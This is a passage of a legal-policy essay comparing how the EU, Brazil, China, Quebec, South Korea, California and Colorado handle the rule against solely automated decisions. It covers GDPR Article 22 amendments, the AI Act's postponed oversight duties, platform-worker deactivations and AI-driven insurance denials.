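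Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In October Rudl expected one in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. According to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, published in early December, Parliament paused its talks after a split inside its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Members had by then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores these amendments, gives the Greens, the Socialists and the Left clearly positive marks for privacy. The scores reflect the site's own judgement and cover the whole package, so they are a weak guide to how Parliament will vote on Article 22.

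### The Uber cases under the proposed rules

In a 2026 study for the European Trade Union Institute, a trade union research centre, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec took four workplace disputes that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim and asked how each would have gone under the Commission's proposed amendments. Turki describes their treatment of the Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola.

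In one of these, six Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse or charge for requests that abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could then object that a driver only wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers did want evidence, and without it they could hardly have shown that software was managing them. The study concludes that workers would have to make narrower requests, fight more refusals and pay for legal help to get information the company already holds.

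The Council's May draft partly meets this objection. It replaces the reference to other purposes with a test of "abusive intention", which the controller must demonstrate. Most of the examples are of people who provoke a refusal to claim compensation, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. A driver who wants to know why the software blocked him does neither. But one example covers requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure, and an employer already in court with a worker might try to fit her request under it.

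In the deactivation case, the Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 and found in 2023 that Uber had closed three drivers' accounts by solely automated decisions. The study argues that the Commission's text would have strengthened Uber's legal position, because Uber could have replied that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a person could have decided instead.

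That seems right, but the drivers would not necessarily have lost. Uber would still have owed them the safeguards that come with the contract exception, and it had given them no chance to reply. The Italian regulator penalised Foodinho on that ground even though it accepted that automation was necessary. The amendment would have moved the dispute from whether Uber could automate to what it owed the drivers afterwards. That shift would disadvantage drivers, because they would be off the platform while they waited for the review.

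This counterfactual is also biased. The study starts from cases that workers won, so a looser rule could only make the outcomes worse for workers or leave them unchanged. The study cannot measure what companies or customers might gain. It does identify which arguments companies could use under a looser rule, and cases that workers won are the right ones to examine for that purpose.

### Postponing the duty of oversight

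The EU changed the AI Act's timetable but not the rule. The duties for high-risk systems in listed uses such as lending and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days before that date postponed them to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready.

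Delaying the rule because standards are missing looks like a dispute about how to apply it, and Zimmermann and colleagues hold that norms survive disputes of that kind. Nobody in the legislative process had to argue that high-risk systems need no human overseer. But scoring software that a provider first sells to banks during the 16-month delay may never have to comply with Article 14 if its design stays the same. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has an obvious reason to launch it before December 2027.

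A second postponement would be more telling. The standards for the Act are now arriving, so lawmakers could not give the same reason again.

### Brazil removes the person from the review

Brazil's legislature came closest to attacking the core of the norm. Its general data protection law of 2018 gave people a right to have a natural person review any decision an organisation had made about them solely by automated means, including credit decisions, but did not ban such decisions.

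That December the president removed the words "by a natural person" by provisional measure. Congress restored a version of the requirement in 2019, leaving the regulator to adjust it to the size of the organisation and the volume of its processing. The new president, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed this in July, and Congress let the veto stand. The law took effect in 2020, so no company ever had to provide a human reviewer under it.

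Brazil's president gave economic reasons for the veto. He argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit-risk analysis, which would harm the supply of loans and even worsen inflation. The norm's defenders must be willing to impose such costs, and he was not. The claim about inflation is hard to believe, since a duty to review only contested refusals would have applied to a small part of all lending.

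Brazilians still have a right to a review and can ask for the criteria behind the decision, but a bank may use a second program to check the first. Someone who cares only about correcting mistakes might accept that if the second program is good and has different data. The remaining right offers almost nothing to anyone who thinks a person should answer for the result. In December 2024, the Brazilian Senate passed an AI bill that would bring back human review for high-risk systems.

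### What other legislatures copied

Few of the newer laws contain a ban. The table compares five of them.

| Law | When it applies | May an organisation decide by machine alone? | What the affected person can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Since November 2021 | Yes, unless the person refuses | An explanation, and the right to refuse a decision taken only by automated means |
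| Quebec: private-sector privacy act | Since September 2023 | Yes | Notice; on request, the reasons and main factors; a chance to put her case to an employee able to review the decision |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Since March 2024 | Yes, unless the person refuses; she cannot refuse if it rests on consent, a law or a contract | An explanation or a review |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | From January 2027 for existing uses | Yes, unless the person opts out in advance | Notice, an explanation, and either the opt-out or an appeal to a human, with some exceptions |
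| Colorado: 2026 law on automated decision-making | From January 2027 | Yes | Notice, correction of wrong data, and human review after an adverse decision |

China and South Korea chose the reading of Article 22 that the CJEU rejected, in which the person has to object. The gap in protection is wider in South Korea, where applicants cannot refuse an automated decision based on a contract or consent, as most loan decisions are. The Chinese law does not specify what happens after a refusal. A bank could presumably respond by having an employee look at the file, or by offering no loan.

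California's rules let a business choose between allowing people to opt out before the software decides and offering them an appeal afterwards to a qualified reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, since only people the decision went against will use it.

Colorado has changed its rule more than any other American state. Its AI Act of 2024 required organisations to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to let people appeal an adverse decision to a human where technically feasible. After companies objected, legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that drops the duty of care but keeps human review after an adverse decision.

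Beyond these five laws, the ban has also spread, mostly where legislators copied the European text nearly whole and less where they drafted their own. South Africa's data protection act, which follows the 1995 directive, forbids solely automated decisions based on a profile unless an exception applies, and Kenya's act of 2019 reproduces much of Article 22.

Copying is also ambiguous evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect states to adopt a rule partly because they want others to think well of them, but a country that hopes for free data flows from the EU has a more practical reason. That practical reason cannot explain everything, because the EU recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019 even though Japan's general law has no rule on automated decisions. Legislators in Quebec and South Korea could probably have left the rule out and still satisfied the EU.

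### Ending a driver's account

In two areas, lawmakers have gone beyond Article 22 and required a human to make certain decisions, with no exception for contract or consent. One is platform work. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Glovo, whether or not they are legally employees. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate their account or contract, or make any other decision that harms them as much.

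The Uber case would have been much simpler under this rule. Nobody would have had to ask whether a temporary block was serious enough to count as a significant effect, because the directive names suspensions. Uber also could not have argued that automation was necessary for the contract. The rule weakens the concern about account closures raised in the trade union study, since the directive's requirement would remain even if Article 22 were loosened. Loosening Article 22 would still affect warehouse workers, job applicants and everyone else whose work does not come through a platform.

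The directive includes several of the conditions that make human review more than a formality. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people need competence, training and the authority to override an automated decision. They are also protected from dismissal and discipline for overriding one, a protection that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a loan clerk who does the same. The platform must give a worker written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if correction is impossible.

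The directive's requirement that a human take the decision has a familiar weakness, because a platform could assign someone to confirm several blocks a minute. An inspector would then have to show that this person doesn't actually decide anything, using much the same evidence that the Amsterdam appeal court asked for.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government is late, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive in court against a private company, so her protection depends on her own parliament. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also proposes to repeal an older regulation on fairness between platforms and businesses. The Council's May draft would keep parts of it in force for now, including those on suspensions and complaints, because the Platform Work Directive refers to them.

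### Refusing medical treatment

In California, health insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will pay for it, and they may refuse if they consider it medically unnecessary. A law in force since January 2025 forbids them to let AI or other software deny, delay or modify care for that reason. Only a licensed doctor or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

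Software may still approve a request by itself. The European Commission's 1992 remarks on lending and Germany's rule on insurance claims draw a similar distinction between approvals and refusals. The distinction makes sense because a patient whose request is approved has no reason to complain, and the insurer's doctors can spend their time on cases in which somebody may go without treatment.

Following the law is expensive for insurers. At five minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied in two months would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for those two months. An insurer facing that cost might deny fewer claims, which may be what the legislators hoped for. It might also have its doctors sign denials faster than they can read the claims, and neither the Californian law nor the European directive sets a minimum time for review.

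Patients may not realize that the law does not cover the many employer health plans that federal law governs. It also applies only to refusals based on medical necessity, so an insurer can still automate a refusal on the ground that the policy excludes the treatment. California had for years required a licensed professional to make medical-necessity denials, and the new law applied that rule to automated decisions. The law is therefore one of the clearer cases of lawmakers writing down an existing norm. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

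Self-interest also played a part. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill, and a rule that only doctors may refuse treatment keeps doctors employed and protects their judgement from insurers. Crootof and colleagues warned that a stated concern about errors can hide a concern about jobs. But the patients' interest was real, and passing a costly rule may require an alliance of this kind. Drivers had unions to press for their interests, but refused borrowers have no comparable organisation, and no legislature has yet said that only a human may refuse a loan.

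### Which parts survive pressure

Lawmakers give up the general ban before the rule's other parts. Britain abolished it for most decisions, the EU's member states defend its wording while widening its main exception, and most of the newer laws never had it. Britain and every draft of the Omnibus keep more of the restrictions on sensitive data. All of these jurisdictions, even Brazil, still require notice and some way to challenge a decision.

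Lawmakers have kept human review nearly everywhere, perhaps because review on request takes so little work. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and a proper review takes half an hour. If a person must read every refusal first, the lender needs 5,000 hours of work. If only the 30 people who object get a review, it needs 15. A legislature under pressure from business can therefore keep review on request without burdening anyone much, so the fact that it does is weak evidence of how strongly lawmakers believe in it. Brazil's veto is more striking because the duty it removed required so little work.

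Rules that cost companies money are better evidence of lawmakers' commitment to the norm. A platform must pay for someone to be on duty at any hour it might suspend a driver, and an insurer must pay doctors to read the file. Lawmakers adopted both rules in 2024, when software could already do much of this work, and both require a person to act before the harm occurs. Neither rule has yet faced a serious repeal attempt, but the platform rule is only now being written into national law, and insurers have had less than two years to find out what theirs costs.
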